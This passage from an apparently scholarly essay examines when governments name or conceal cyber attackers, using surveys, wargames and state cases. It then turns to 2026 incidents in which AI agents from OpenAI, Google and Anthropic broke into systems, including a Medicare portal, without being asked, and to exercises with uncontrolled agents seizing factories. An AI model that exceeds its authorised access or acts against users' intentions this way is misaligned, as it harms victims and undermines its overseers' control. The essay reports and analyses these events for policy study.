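People still held humans to a stricter standard. Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles in a third study, so that an AI told a person to make money and the person chose to hack. Participants rated the person's blame at about 94, 20 points higher than the AI's for the same choice. When an AI ordered the hacking and a person carried it out, participants again blamed the person more.

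Another study added the company that built the system. In one version, the company found in testing that the AI could attack banks and released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the company skipped the tests, and the AI later chose to hack on its own. Participants judged the company about the same in both versions. When the AI had acted on its own, they rated the company and the AI similarly as causes of the loss. Including the company reduced the responsibility participants assigned to the user, but hardly reduced what they assigned to the AI.

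In the last study, Carro and Lagnado split the system into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, participants' blame of the user fell from 50 to 28. They blamed the tool (79) somewhat more than the model (70).

These results suggest that if an AI agent broke into a hospital without orders, the public would blame the agent and the company behind it far more than the person using it. If someone had ordered the break-in, the public would mostly blame that person but still see the company as an important cause. A government that announced the break-in without saying who ordered it could therefore shift blame towards the agent and the company.

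Nobody in the stories worked for a government, so applying these findings to states is an inference. The stories also set out exactly what each party had done, which real investigators may take months to discover. Carro and Lagnado measured blame, but didn't ask whether participants wanted a lawsuit, a ban or a military response. It is also hard to say what most people would understand by retaliation against a piece of software.

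### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND, an American research organisation, has run an exercise in which current and former government advisers had to respond to an attack before they knew whether an AI system was behind it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, called Robot Insurgency, over two months beginning in spring 2025. RAND designed it to last two hours. Each group had between 11 and 14 players, 50 in all.

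The players played members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security. A facilitator played the national security adviser. In the first turn, players learned that a cyber attack had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. There were reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible.

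In the second turn, a week later in the story, the players heard that the culprits were uncontrolled AI agents. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had started to take over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew what they wanted.

In every run, the players argued in the first turn about who was responsible, because the right response depended on it. They saw an attack by China as an act of war that called for an assertive response, including moves to stop China from acting in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players might want a broad international coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI agent, the United States would need to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks before the agent spread further. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close help at the same time.

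Misattribution would therefore have been disastrous in this scenario, since the government might have begun a confrontation with the country whose help it most needed. The players asked for a way to analyse AI systems and trace attacks quickly. They wanted to know who owned the agents and whether the attack was deliberate or an accident. They also recognised that private AI companies had much of the necessary expertise and that the owners of the affected networks would have much of the information.

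They also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. A government can take such steps without naming anyone. Asking China for help, by contrast, would require Washington to tell Beijing at least something about the cause, which would be a form of private attribution.

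Two of the four groups discussed how the public would react. In the first turn, they wanted to prevent a panic that might limit their choices. In the second, they also considered what people might do to protect themselves from the AI. The issues Smith and colleagues list include no proposal from a player to withhold the cause from the public, although fear of panic is an obvious motive for secrecy.

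This is weak evidence of what officials would do in a real crisis. The players' job was to advise the president on a response, and the note-takers were looking for issues, capabilities and plans relevant to that response, so they could have left out a passing suggestion of secrecy. The scenario also made secrecy look pointless. The attack killed people in Los Angeles and struck other countries, so officials couldn't have hidden it, though they might have hidden its cause for a while.

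### Exercises in Europe and Washington

RAND Europe later ran a related exercise in Germany, the Netherlands and France with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report that 15 to 20 senior officials in each country played members of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, an invented AI model, for large numbers of cyber attacks. In the second turn, an equally capable competitor with few safeguards appeared. It was open-weight, so anyone could download it and run it on their own computers, and the government could no longer control access by pressuring one company.

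Here the players knew from the start that criminals were responsible and which model they had used. The political difficulty was that the government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer. To act against the company, the government would have to turn on a national asset and admit that it had supervised the company badly. A government could therefore stay silent to protect itself and a company it had supported, even without concerns about escalation or foreign rivals.

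The governments in the exercise also depended on what the developer chose to share. They had no reliable way to check the model's risks for themselves, and the developer's own assessment might be biased. A government in that position may not have the facts it needs to decide whether to name a culprit. The officials wanted independent technical experts and suggested using public funding and contracts to get more information from developers.

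The officials found specific, practical information for those most at risk more useful than broad warnings or silence. A hospital that might be attacked through FlowGPT needs to know what to block and repair, but it may not need to know which criminal group is behind the attacks. The finding is good evidence against saying nothing, but it leaves open whether the government should name the attacker. The officials disagreed about how widely to share what they knew about threats. Some options limited sharing to trusted allies, while others included possible adversaries.

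The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation in Washington on 8 April 2025. Participants first received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company. They then saw signs of foreign interference, then weaknesses in infrastructure, and finally a hint that China might have developed artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

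Players represented American agencies such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign actors including China. They struggled to verify the intelligence, choose a proportionate response and coordinate with one another. One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for such events. The published account does not cover whether the players wanted to name a culprit or keep quiet, so it mainly confirms how uncertain officials might be when making that choice.

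### What surveys and exercises can measure

Surveys record what people say they want, but respondents who choose an airstrike don't face the consequences, as a president would. A president also sees intelligence that respondents don't. Surveys are still relevant because leaders in Carson's account fear the public's reaction, but those leaders act on the reaction they expect, and they may be wrong about it.

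The main gap for the study of silence is that the researchers never told one group of respondents that their own government had identified the attacker and hidden the name, and then measured how they felt about it. Instead, they varied how certain the government was, how it was attacked, or whether the attacker admitted it. These experiments therefore don't test Weeks's worry that voters would punish a leader for keeping such a secret, or measure the loss from exposure in the inequality given earlier. Nearly all the respondents were also American, which is a weakness for a theory that depends on two governments worrying about their hawks.

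Exercises let players argue, ask for information and change their minds, as real officials do. But four sessions are too few to show how officials generally behave. Of the 50 players in *Robot Insurgency*, 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and 11 of the 17 current or former government officials were in a single group. Every group also faced nearly the same events. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) used a wargame with 580 players to test hypotheses about cyber weapons and nuclear stability. With that many players, researchers can compare groups instead of relying on what a few people said.

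Robot Insurgency had no team playing China, so nobody could notice American restraint and return it. The European exercises had the same limitation because all participants played members of one cabinet. A better test of collusion would give each of two teams damaging information about the other and an audience to which they could reveal it.

Researchers sometimes pair a survey with a game to see whether the results agree. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes crisis games in which the players representing Beijing preferred to wait, gather intelligence and use diplomacy instead of launching cyber attacks. A survey experiment with 800 people found similar restraint. About 52 per cent chose to de-escalate, 30 per cent chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 per cent wanted an offensive response.

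Surveys and wargames don't always produce the same results. In a comparison involving low-yield nuclear weapons, survey respondents were more likely to escalate when such weapons were available, but the tendency was weaker among wargame players. If the same is true of public accusations, surveys may overstate how much naming an attacker would push leaders towards war.

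## Governments' record of naming and not naming cyber attackers

Surveys may overstate how far an accusation pushes leaders towards war, so this section looks at what governments have done after real attacks. In 2007 governments almost never formally blamed another state for a cyber attack. They now do so regularly, but still stay silent about many.

### From Estonia to the first indictment

In April 2007 the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn. Riots followed, and for about three weeks internet traffic overwhelmed the websites of Estonian ministries, newspapers and banks. Estonia's foreign minister said some of the traffic came from Russian government computers. NATO sent experts but did not accuse anyone, and by September Estonia's defence minister had conceded he could not say for certain that the Kremlin had directed the attacks. Russia refused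 to help the investigators, and the only person an Estonian court convicted was a local student, who paid a fine.

Similar attacks hit Georgian government websites in August 2008, while Russia and Georgia were at war. Georgia blamed Russia, but its Western partners made no formal accusation. Much of the traffic came from volunteers who had found target lists and software on Russian-language websites, so the Russian state's role was unclear. Hackers struck Georgian websites again in October 2019, and this time Britain, the United States and other governments named Russia's GRU within four months.

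Between the two attacks on Georgia, the United States began publicly accusing other states. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies and a labour organisation for commercial advantage. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Rupp and Paulus, 2023) treats this as the department's first public attribution of a cyber operation to another state. The officers were in China, out of reach of American courts, so the charges worked mainly as a public accusation with unusually detailed evidence.

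Egloff and Smeets note that prosecutors unsealed the charges while the United States and China were preparing for a presidential summit, and that this timing helped move cyber security up the agenda. China responded to the charges by suspending a joint working group on cyber security.

Other governments then began to make accusations together. On 4 October 2018, the Dutch exposed the four GRU officers caught in The Hague, and a US grand jury charged the same four men and three colleagues. By the end of the next day, 17 other states and two international organisations had made accusations of their own or given diplomatic support. In NATO's *Statement of condemnation by the North Atlantic Council* (2025), the allies recognised that France, the United Kingdom and the United States had recently attributed attacks to the GRU, as had Estonia, which had been unable to prove who attacked it in 2007.

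### How often governments name a state

Rupp and Paulus collected 164 official statements in which four governments tied a cyber operation to another state. The United States made 109 of them, Germany 32, Australia 17 and Japan 6. Some statements named individual officers and others named only a hacker group associated with a state, so the totals somewhat overstate how often these governments openly blamed another government.

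The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research database, gives a wider count. Rupp and Paulus found that in August 2023 it listed 259 incidents that the victim's own government or a state agency had attributed.

States rarely join together to accuse a cyber attacker. *Re-ordering accountability* (2026) identifies 20 cases between 2015 and 2025 in which two or more states publicly named the same actor, or fewer than two a year. The early cases mostly concerned disruptive attacks linked to Russia. From 2023, spying and intrusions into critical infrastructure linked to China became more prominent. The most frequent form was an endorsement by an alliance or regional body, but joint technical advisories describing what network operators should look for were becoming more common. EuRepoC's *Attribution Tracker* also describes joint attributions as "exceptionally rare", which is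 to be expected because the article uses EuRepoC's data.

These numbers look small beside the number of attacks. *Cyber Activity Balance 2025*, by Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger, counts 211 operations against targets in the European Union in 2024 and 179 in 2025. The gap doesn't measure tacit non-attribution, because criminals and activists carry out many recorded operations, and a government may not know who was behind others. No dataset counts the cases in which a government knew who the attacker was but didn't name them.

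Singapore's minister K. Shanmugam told reporters in July 2025 that the government discloses far fewer incidents than occur, and that it withholds the rest for reasons of national security or public interest (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Doorstop on Cybersecurity Incident*). This is only a rough indication of how often Singapore chooses not to name an attacker, because he was speaking of whole incidents, presumably including some whose attackers it hasn't identified.

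Some governments that seem to have chosen not to name an attacker are just slow to do so. In EuRepoC's data, most attributions come within four months of the start of an incident, but some take 50 months or longer. Many of the quick ones come from security companies or from hackers claiming credit, and official accusations tend to be slower. So if a government hasn't named the attacker after a year, it is hard to tell whether it has decided not to.

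The number of states making public accusations is also growing. China began doing so in 2020, and in June 2023 Russia's security service blamed the US National Security Agency for compromising thousands of Apple phones. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that more states began naming alleged attackers in 2025. One was Samoa, which has fewer than 250,000 people. According to The Diplomat's *Calibrated Signals* (2025), Samoa's cyber security team named APT40, a group widely believed to have links to China, in a public advisory that February. Samoa was the first Pacific island country to attribute a campaign to a known state-linked group.

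### Fear, secrets, doubt and allies

The best-known case of a government staying silent for fear of escalation is the American response to Russian interference in the 2016 election, which officials first raised with Russia in private. The director of the CIA warned his Russian counterpart in August, and President Obama warned President Putin in person in September. The government made no public accusation until 7 October. Former officials later explained that they had worried about provoking Russia into attacking voting systems before election day. They had also worried that an accusation would look like an attempt to help the Democratic candidate, and their agencies were still firming up the evidence. It is impossible to say how long fear of escalation alone would have kept them quiet.

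Hackers stole the personal records of about 22 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management. In June 2015 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called China the "leading suspect". The following month, officials told *The Washington Post* that the administration had decided not to blame China formally, in part because it did not want to reveal its evidence and intelligence sources. They also regarded the theft as ordinary espionage, which the United States practises too. That helps explain why, a year earlier, the same administration had charged Chinese officers who stole from companies for commercial gain.

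The Dutch had less of this motive to stay silent. Egloff and Smeets point out that officers had caught the Russians in the act, so a press conference revealed little that Russia didn't already know. If the Dutch had learned of the operation by breaking into the GRU's computers, they would have lost that access by showing the evidence.

The most innocent reason for a government to stay silent is weak evidence, as in Estonia in 2007, where a minister admitted the evidence was uncertain. According to press reports in April 2026, Germany suspected Russia of a spying campaign but did not formally attribute it, whereas the Netherlands named Russia. Germany's reason is less clear. Its investigators may have had less evidence than the Dutch, or its government may have wanted more certainty before speaking or had diplomatic reasons to wait. Egloff and Smeets would expect governments to respond differently,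 because their evidence, their relations with the attacker and their ways of following up an accusation all vary.

Allies also spy on each other, and they rarely say so officially. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 indicated that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had broken into Belgacom, Belgium's largest telephone company. In 2018 the Belgian press reported that federal prosecutors had reached the same conclusion in a confidential report. The Belgian government still made no formal accusation against Britain. The alliance between the two countries is the most likely reason, but the government didn't explain why, and prosecutors may have lacked evidence that would stand up in court.

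### Singapore names a group but no state

Trade is an even harder motive to document. Governments in the Indo-Pacific have reasons to avoid offending China. RUSI's *Public Cyber Attribution in the Global South*, which draws on two workshops with specialists in December 2025, reports that economic and political priorities there often outweigh concern about hacking. That is a general attitude, however, and there is no well-documented case of a government that identified a cyber attacker and kept quiet to protect its trade.

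Singapore, which trades heavily with China, did not name the culprits behind the theft of medical records in 2018. The government argued that naming them would not help the situation or make the country more secure, according to Techgoondu's *Facing attack on critical infrastructure, Singapore calls out hackers this time* (2025). In July 2025 the government named UNC3886 as the group attacking its vital infrastructure, but it did not name a state.

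A reporter pointed out to Shanmugam that the security company Mandiant had linked the group to China, and asked whether Singapore feared retaliation for calling it out. He replied, "No I think that's speculative." RSIS takes "speculative" to refer to the link to China, but in the transcript he could equally have meant the suggestion about retaliation. He added that Singapore was confident about which group was responsible, but he left open whether it was linked to China and gave no trade or diplomatic reason for doing so.

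The Diplomat interprets Singapore's decision not to name China as a way to show awareness of the threat while refusing to take a side between the great powers. Mandiant had already publicly linked UNC3886 to China, so Singapore could name the group and leave people to look up the connection. Digital Watch's *Singapore probes cyberattacks on critical infrastructure linked to UNC3886* reports that the Chinese embassy still complained, denying any connection to the group and calling the allegations "groundless smears and accusations".

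The embassy's complaint evidently did not discourage Singapore, which later released more details of the attack. In The Straits Times' *Pointed signals*, the RUSI researcher Louise Marie Hurel describes this as hedging rather than escalation. India and Pakistan use a similar method, according to RUSI, naming hacker groups without explicitly tying them to the other country, even though the two have recently clashed militarily. In some cases the central government says nothing and leaves any accusation to the police or private companies.

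### Israel and Iran, 2020 to 2021

On 24 April 2020 hackers tried to disrupt Israel's water and sewage systems, possibly by changing the chemical balance of the water. They did little damage. On 9 May the computers that direct traffic at Iran's Shahid Rajaee port crashed, and the port was out of action for days. Neither government claimed its part in this exchange, but American newspapers traced the first attack to Iran's Revolutionary Guards and the second to Israel.

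Baram, Ram and Ben Israel (2021), in *Cyberwar Between Iran and Israel Out in the Open*, suggest that this publicity may have driven the escalation, because each side had to show that it would not let an attack go unanswered. The dates only weakly support this. On 7 May, an Israeli newspaper published a report blaming Iran, but the port attack came two days later, which left very little time to prepare such an operation. An attempt to tamper with civilians' drinking water would also have given Israel a strong reason to respond even if it had stayed secret.

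A series of fires and explosions at Iranian sites followed that summer, including one on 2 July at the Natanz nuclear facility. Western sources at first suspected a cyber attack at Natanz, though later accounts blamed an explosive device. Iran initially called the explosion an accident. Senior officials then claimed to have identified the attackers but said they preferred not to expose them. If the claim was true, Iran was practising tacit non-attribution and openly admitting it, which is very rare. The officials may also have been bluffing and not known who was responsible.

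At about the same time, a foreign ministry spokesman warned that there would be "a very serious response" if Iran concluded that a foreign government had a hand in the explosion. This is the closest there is to a documented case of a government staying silent to avoid having to respond. After that warning, any official who named Israel would also have been promising retaliation, so a government that wasn't ready to retaliate had good reason not to announce its conclusion. This explanation is inferred from Iranian officials' public statements, because records of their discussions are not available.

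Iran probably also wanted to avoid embarrassment. When a blast near Tehran lit up the sky in June, the defence ministry blamed a gas leak in a "public area". But soldiers rather than firefighters put out the fire, and a BBC correspondent's source said the explosion happened on a military base. Baram and colleagues argue that such stories can make a government look unable to control its own territory. Gulf governments have tried to limit embarrassment after publicised intrusions in other ways, such as playing down the damage, praising their own response and accusing somebody else.

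A victim that names its attacker may still be embarrassed about how far the attack got. In August 2026 the US Justice Department named a Chinese platform, then changed its description of the US agencies involved from "hacked", meaning that the intruders got in, to "targeted", meaning only that they tried. The department may have been correcting a mistake, but the change also made the agencies look better and left outsiders unsure how serious the attack had been.

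INSS's *First an Inch, then a Mile* recounts that on 5 July 2020 *The New York Times* quoted an unnamed Middle Eastern intelligence source who said Israel was responsible for the sabotage at Natanz. Avigdor Liberman, a former Israeli defence minister, accused a senior Israeli intelligence official of the leak and called it a flagrant violation of Israel's policy of ambiguity. If he was right, one official had disclosed Israel's role while the rest of the government stayed silent.

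The exchange continued through 2021. Good Authority's *How the cyberwar between Iran and Israel has intensified* lists attacks on Iran's transport systems in July and, in October, a hack of an Israeli hosting company whose users' personal details then appeared online. The same month, an attack disabled petrol stations across Iran for more than three days. Baram reports in *Israel and Iran's Cyberwar Is Increasingly Targeting Civilians* that Iran blamed Israel and the United States. Iran had held back from naming Israel over an earlier attack at a closed nuclear site, but it did so over this one, which millions of drivers had noticed. This is what one would expect if silence works best when the public can't see the damage.

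### What the accused say

Brown and Fazal (2021) found in *#SorryNotSorry* that states accused of a cyber attack typically neither confirm nor deny responsibility. Some refuse to comment. Others issue what Brown and Fazal call a non-denial denial, in which the state seems to reject the charge but never says it didn't do it.

After the incident at Natanz, Israel's defence minister, Benny Gantz, neither confirmed nor denied Israeli involvement. He said, "Not every incident that transpires in Iran necessarily has something to do with us," which is consistent with Israel having caused most of them. Israel had flatly denied involvement in the explosion in June, so he could have denied involvement in this one too.

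Brown and Fazal argue that a state benefits from being suspected of a cyber attack without admitting to it. Rivals may come to think that the state has impressive cyber weapons and is willing to use them, and the state avoids the risk of escalation that an open admission would bring. If Brown and Fazal are right, a victim that keeps the attack secret can deprive the attacker of some of this benefit, because nobody outside the two governments will know that the attack happened.

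It is also easier for the victim to hold back when the attacker is evasive. A government that wants to avoid a confrontation can tell its hawks that nobody has admitted anything. In the experiments on the Persian Gulf tankers, a denial by Iran made Americans less eager to escalate, which suggests that this could work, at least when the evidence isn't overwhelming.

*Public Secrets* (2023) finds that less democratic countries tend to issue public denials. China's embassy in Singapore, for example, issued a denial and added that China opposes all cyber attacks and does not encourage, support or condone hacking. Researchers classifying such a reply could reasonably disagree about whether it denies the particular attack or only states a general policy. China has also responded to accusations by making its own, including that the National Security Agency broke into a Chinese military research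 university.

### The case for naming and the case for choosing

Governments that favour naming attackers hope to deter further attacks. The Dutch cyber defence strategy says that a state held to account will calculate differently from an attacker that can operate in complete anonymity. In a commentary on the British government's silence after a 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover, RUSI argues that Britain could strengthen deterrence by naming attackers, without fear of escalation. The attack closed the carmaker's factories for five weeks and cost nearly £2 billion. Officials were fairly sure which criminals were responsible, but kept that within classified channels. Since no state was accused, Carson's explanation of silence doesn't easily apply.

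Naming may also help to establish rules. In 2015, UN members agreed on 11 voluntary norms for behaviour in cyberspace, but a norm has little effect if nobody objects when a state breaks it. Gil Baram argues in *Cyber Diplomacy through Official Public Attribution* that accusations can gradually shape what governments regard as acceptable. Egloff and Smeets partly agree, warning that if an activity is tolerated for long, states may conclude that it is legitimate.

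The most practical argument for naming an attacker is that it helps other possible victims protect themselves. Anne Neuberger, then a senior official at the National Security Agency, used this argument to explain why the agency had announced that the GRU was exploiting a particular software flaw. Network administrators have far more flaws than they have time to fix, and they move quickly when they hear that a foreign intelligence service is using one. Her argument is persuasive, but it requires only that the agency say a state is involved, since administrators would presumably install the same update whether that state was Russia or China.

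Egloff and Smeets accept naming but object to treating it as good in itself. They recommend "strategic, coordinated pragmatism", in which a government keeps consistent goals but weighs the possible harm in each case. The right choice depends on the goal. A government that wants to set a norm should name attackers for acts that it and its allies don't commit. The Dutch case suited this purpose poorly because Western agencies also spy on international organisations. It was much better for exposing the GRU's methods and supporting Britain after the poisoning of Sergei Skripal.

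They also list ways in which naming can backfire:

- The attacker learns what the victim can see, and may change its methods or disappear for a while.
- Some attackers welcome the attention. If the Islamic State briefly overloaded a British government website, an official accusation would mostly make the group look more dangerous than it was.
- Other states may copy a tactic. Some observers think Iran expanded its online influence campaigns after seeing how much attention Russia's had received in the United States.
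- An official accusation can damage a later trial, because the government has already declared the defendant guilty.
- A government that accuses others regularly makes it normal for them to do the same.

The last of these has happened, as China and Russia now make their own accusations. Whether that is bad depends on whether the accusations are true, which outsiders often can't tell. Rupp and Paulus found that only some of the Western statements they studied mentioned evidence, and very few gave the government's level of confidence. RUSI reports that Western governments have struggled to win support from countries in the Global South, partly because they share too little information to back up their claims. The Stimson Center (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends shared standards of evidence, which would let governments judge accusations from Beijing and Washington in the same way.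 But those standards would also force accusers to reveal more, which would strengthen one of the main motives for staying silent.

### What naming has achieved

Egloff and Smeets cite a study by Columbia University researchers of what nine sophisticated hacker groups did after public disclosures about them. As a deterrent, the disclosures "unequivocally failed", since the groups resumed their operations. But the groups paused first, which suggests that they lost time and perhaps tools. They may have paused more because the disclosures included technical details that let defenders block them than because anybody named their government. A victim could publish those details without naming the government.

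The American indictment of 2014 is the best candidate for a case in which naming changed a state's policy. In September 2015 China and the United States agreed not to steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial advantage. FireEye reported the next year that intrusions by groups based in China had fallen sharply, starting around the middle of 2014, soon after the charges and more than a year before the agreement. The timing suggests the charges may have helped, but there are other possible causes. President Xi Jinping was reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, which would have interrupted officers' hacking for private clients, and the United States was threatening sanctions. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement, so the improvement did not last.

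More recent assessments are gloomier. Stimson Center's *Attribution and Responsive Action*, an account of a 2026 workshop, says that malicious activity by states shows little sign of easing. Participants in RUSI's workshops thought that attribution does not stop hacking or change an adversary's behaviour unless it comes with something more painful, such as sanctions or indictments.

Even then the effect may be small. Chatham House's *Holding state-sponsored hackers and other cyber proxies to account* (2026) reviews the legal, economic and operational measures Ukraine and its allies have taken against hackers who work on Russia's behalf. It concludes that these measures have had tactical successes but have not strategically degraded what hostile hackers can do. There might still have been more attacks without the accusations. Nobody can observe what would have happened, and better detection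 also makes attacks seem more frequent.

There is just as little evidence that naming causes wars. No government is known to have launched an armed attack because another had publicly accused it of hacking. Accused governments usually respond with a denial, a counter-accusation or a diplomatic gesture, such as China's suspension of the working group in 2014. The exchange between Israel and Iran did escalate, but newspapers did most of the early naming, and the attacks themselves are a simpler explanation for the escalation.

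This record doesn't prove that the fear of escalation is groundless. Governments choose which attackers to name, and they may have kept quiet in the cases where an accusation would have been dangerous. Most of the attacks they did attribute involved spying or temporary disruption, with no deaths to retaliate for. The pilots over Korea were killing people, and no government has yet had to decide whether to name another state for a cyber attack that killed on a comparable scale.

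## Who named whom in the AI incidents of 2026

On 24 September 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an AI agent belonging to the American company OpenAI had broken into a government website. OpenAI had emailed a government agency about the break-in two weeks earlier, so the government didn't have to work out who was responsible, but the company decided when it would find out. The United States had to find out about the Soviet pilots for itself, because the Soviet Union never disclosed them.

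### The Medicare portal

The website published statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent was internal to OpenAI, lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, and had been assigned to research medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from another government health body, it broke into the Medicare site and took both published and unpublished files. The government said the agent had not reached anyone's personal information.

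Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, compared the data to something behind a low fence that the agent had climbed. "It wasn't asked to," he said, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). OpenAI also said its models had taken actions it did not intend, so by both accounts the AI acted without authorisation.

Many of the dates come from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released them on 23 November after a senator asked for them.

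| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the Medicare site |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's cyber security staff find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness OpenAI had described, and the agency informs the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency |
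| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing |
| 24 September | Albanese names OpenAI |

Some reports date the break-in to 18 June, because it happened before dawn in Australia, when it was still the previous day in America. KBIA's report, from the Associated Press, gives 18 July. That date doesn't fit the released documents, and it would make OpenAI look a month quicker than it was.

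OpenAI told the Australian government about the break-in 83 days after it happened, but may not have known about it for much of that time. Its staff found the incident while reviewing billions of past agent runs. They had recorded it by 12 August, so the company knew for at least 29 days before telling the government.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had delayed because it "wanted to understand more of the facts" before speaking to those affected, Information Age reports. He called the response "not good enough" and said OpenAI had learned that it was better to tell people something early, even with partial information.

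Governments give a similar reason when they are slow to name an attacker, but it is weaker coming from OpenAI. A government that speaks too early may blame the wrong country, whereas OpenAI already knew the agent was its own. It could have warned Services Australia about the weakness in the agency's website before it knew exactly which files the agent had read. The company did use some of the time to check for harm, since its email said a review had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Embarrassment could also explain part of the delay, because OpenAI had admitted to another break-in by its agents only weeks earlier, but nothing Kwon said confirms that motive.

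OpenAI caused a further delay by writing to a mailbox meant for security tips from the public. Almost 36 hours passed before anyone at the agency dealt with the email, and the message took nine days to get from the mailbox to the prime minister's office. Albanese called this manner of disclosure "unacceptable" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI*). Here the culprit quietly informed the victim, whereas Egloff and Smeets write about private attribution as a victim complaining quietly to the culprit.

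### Canberra's two weeks

The Australian government didn't know about the break-in before September, so its silence over the summer was not a choice. Kwon agreed that the break-in might never have been discovered if OpenAI had not sent the email.

The government's own silence began on 11 September, when Services Australia staff read an email that identified the incident and the company behind it. The public heard 13 days later. For most of that time, few senior people knew. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* says the agency contacted Gallagher in the week after the email and that the prime minister's office found out at the weekend. Albanese's office therefore kept the matter quiet for about five days.

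Gallagher said the government was not confident it knew what the agent had been doing until the technical briefing on 22 September. Albanese spoke two days after that briefing, which supports her account. The government also had a practical reason to wait, because it needed time to close the site and move its data somewhere safer before disclosing the security flaw. That is an inference, though Gallagher did say that officials had done both by the time she spoke.

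The released messages show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to. They had reason to, because in the week before Albanese spoke, the company had said it was introducing a new framework for disclosing such incidents. Their worry suggests that they expected the news to come out and wanted to choose when, not that they planned to keep it secret permanently. But it doesn't show what the government would have done if OpenAI had promised to say nothing, which would have been a better test of whether officials wanted silence.

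By the earlier inequality, Australia had little to gain from silence. The chance of exposure was high because the culprit itself might talk, and naming a company carried almost no risk of escalation because Altman could not retaliate as a state could. He and Albanese were both in New York for the United Nations General Assembly, and Albanese complained to him by telephone before telling reporters. Naming OpenAI may also have helped the government politically, since Information Age notes that the incident strengthened the government's case for a law on AI safety.

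The announcement forced Albanese to promise an inquiry into why Australia's security agencies had missed the break-in and whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI. A government that mainly wanted to avoid embarrassment might have fixed the website and said nothing, so the case is some evidence that a democratic government will name an AI company even when doing so exposes the government's own failings. But it was an easy case, because the harm was small, the culprit had confessed, and Marles could say that the data was "not particularly sensitive".

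### Hugging Face, Gemini and the hundred notices

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack, on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents only on 20 July, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and told the public later that month.

The public knew of the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible. OpenAI then stayed silent about its role for at most 11 days, compared with at least 29 in the Medicare case. It may have moved faster because the attack was more serious. It also had less to gain by waiting, because the attack was already public and OpenAI could hide only that the agents were its own. Hugging Face, the victim, could look for the culprit itself, and being found out would have been far worse for OpenAI than admitting its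 role.

METR, an outside research organisation that tests AI systems, later examined the evidence and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. An independent account is useful even when nobody disputes who was responsible, because a company that names itself still has reasons to describe its own conduct favourably.

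Intrusions involving Google's Gemini models took place in May, and Google confirmed them about four months later, in September, after a press report. The dates alone don't show how much of the delay was a choice, because the company may have discovered the intrusions late, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case, or told the victims privately long before it told anyone else. Still, confirming an incident after a press report is weaker evidence of openness than announcing it unprompted.

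Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The company told the Australian inquiry that it had looked for similar cases involving Australian government systems and found none, and that it would report any it found "within a matter of days, or sooner".

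A company that delays an admission is hiding its own responsibility, much as the Soviet Union hid its pilots. Carson's term "collusion" does not describe this, but rather the silence of the United States, which knew about the pilots and did not reveal them. Once the company privately notifies the victim, the victim is in the American position, because it knows who did it and has to decide whether to tell anyone.

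OpenAI says it has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents acted against their users' intentions. It has also confirmed that its agents reached data in at least five Australian federal and state government websites. These incidents could be the largest set of cases in which victims know exactly who harmed them, because OpenAI told them itself.

The figure counts notices. It doesn't separate governments from companies, or organisations that have told the public from those that haven't, so it doesn't show that 100 organisations kept silent. Many incidents may also have been trivial, and a firm might see no reason to announce that an agent once opened a page it shouldn't have. To find out how often governments keep quiet about harm by AI agents, a researcher would need to get the list of recipients and check what each has said.

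The total also depends on how hard OpenAI looks. In the week before Kwon's testimony, the company said it was using around 7,000 specialised processors to search about 50 petabytes of records for further incidents, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. Few victims could do anything similar, because the records belong to the company. If an agent leaves no trace that its victim notices, the company's records may be the only ones, whereas historians of covert war can wait for two governments to open their archives and compare them.

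### The American outages of November

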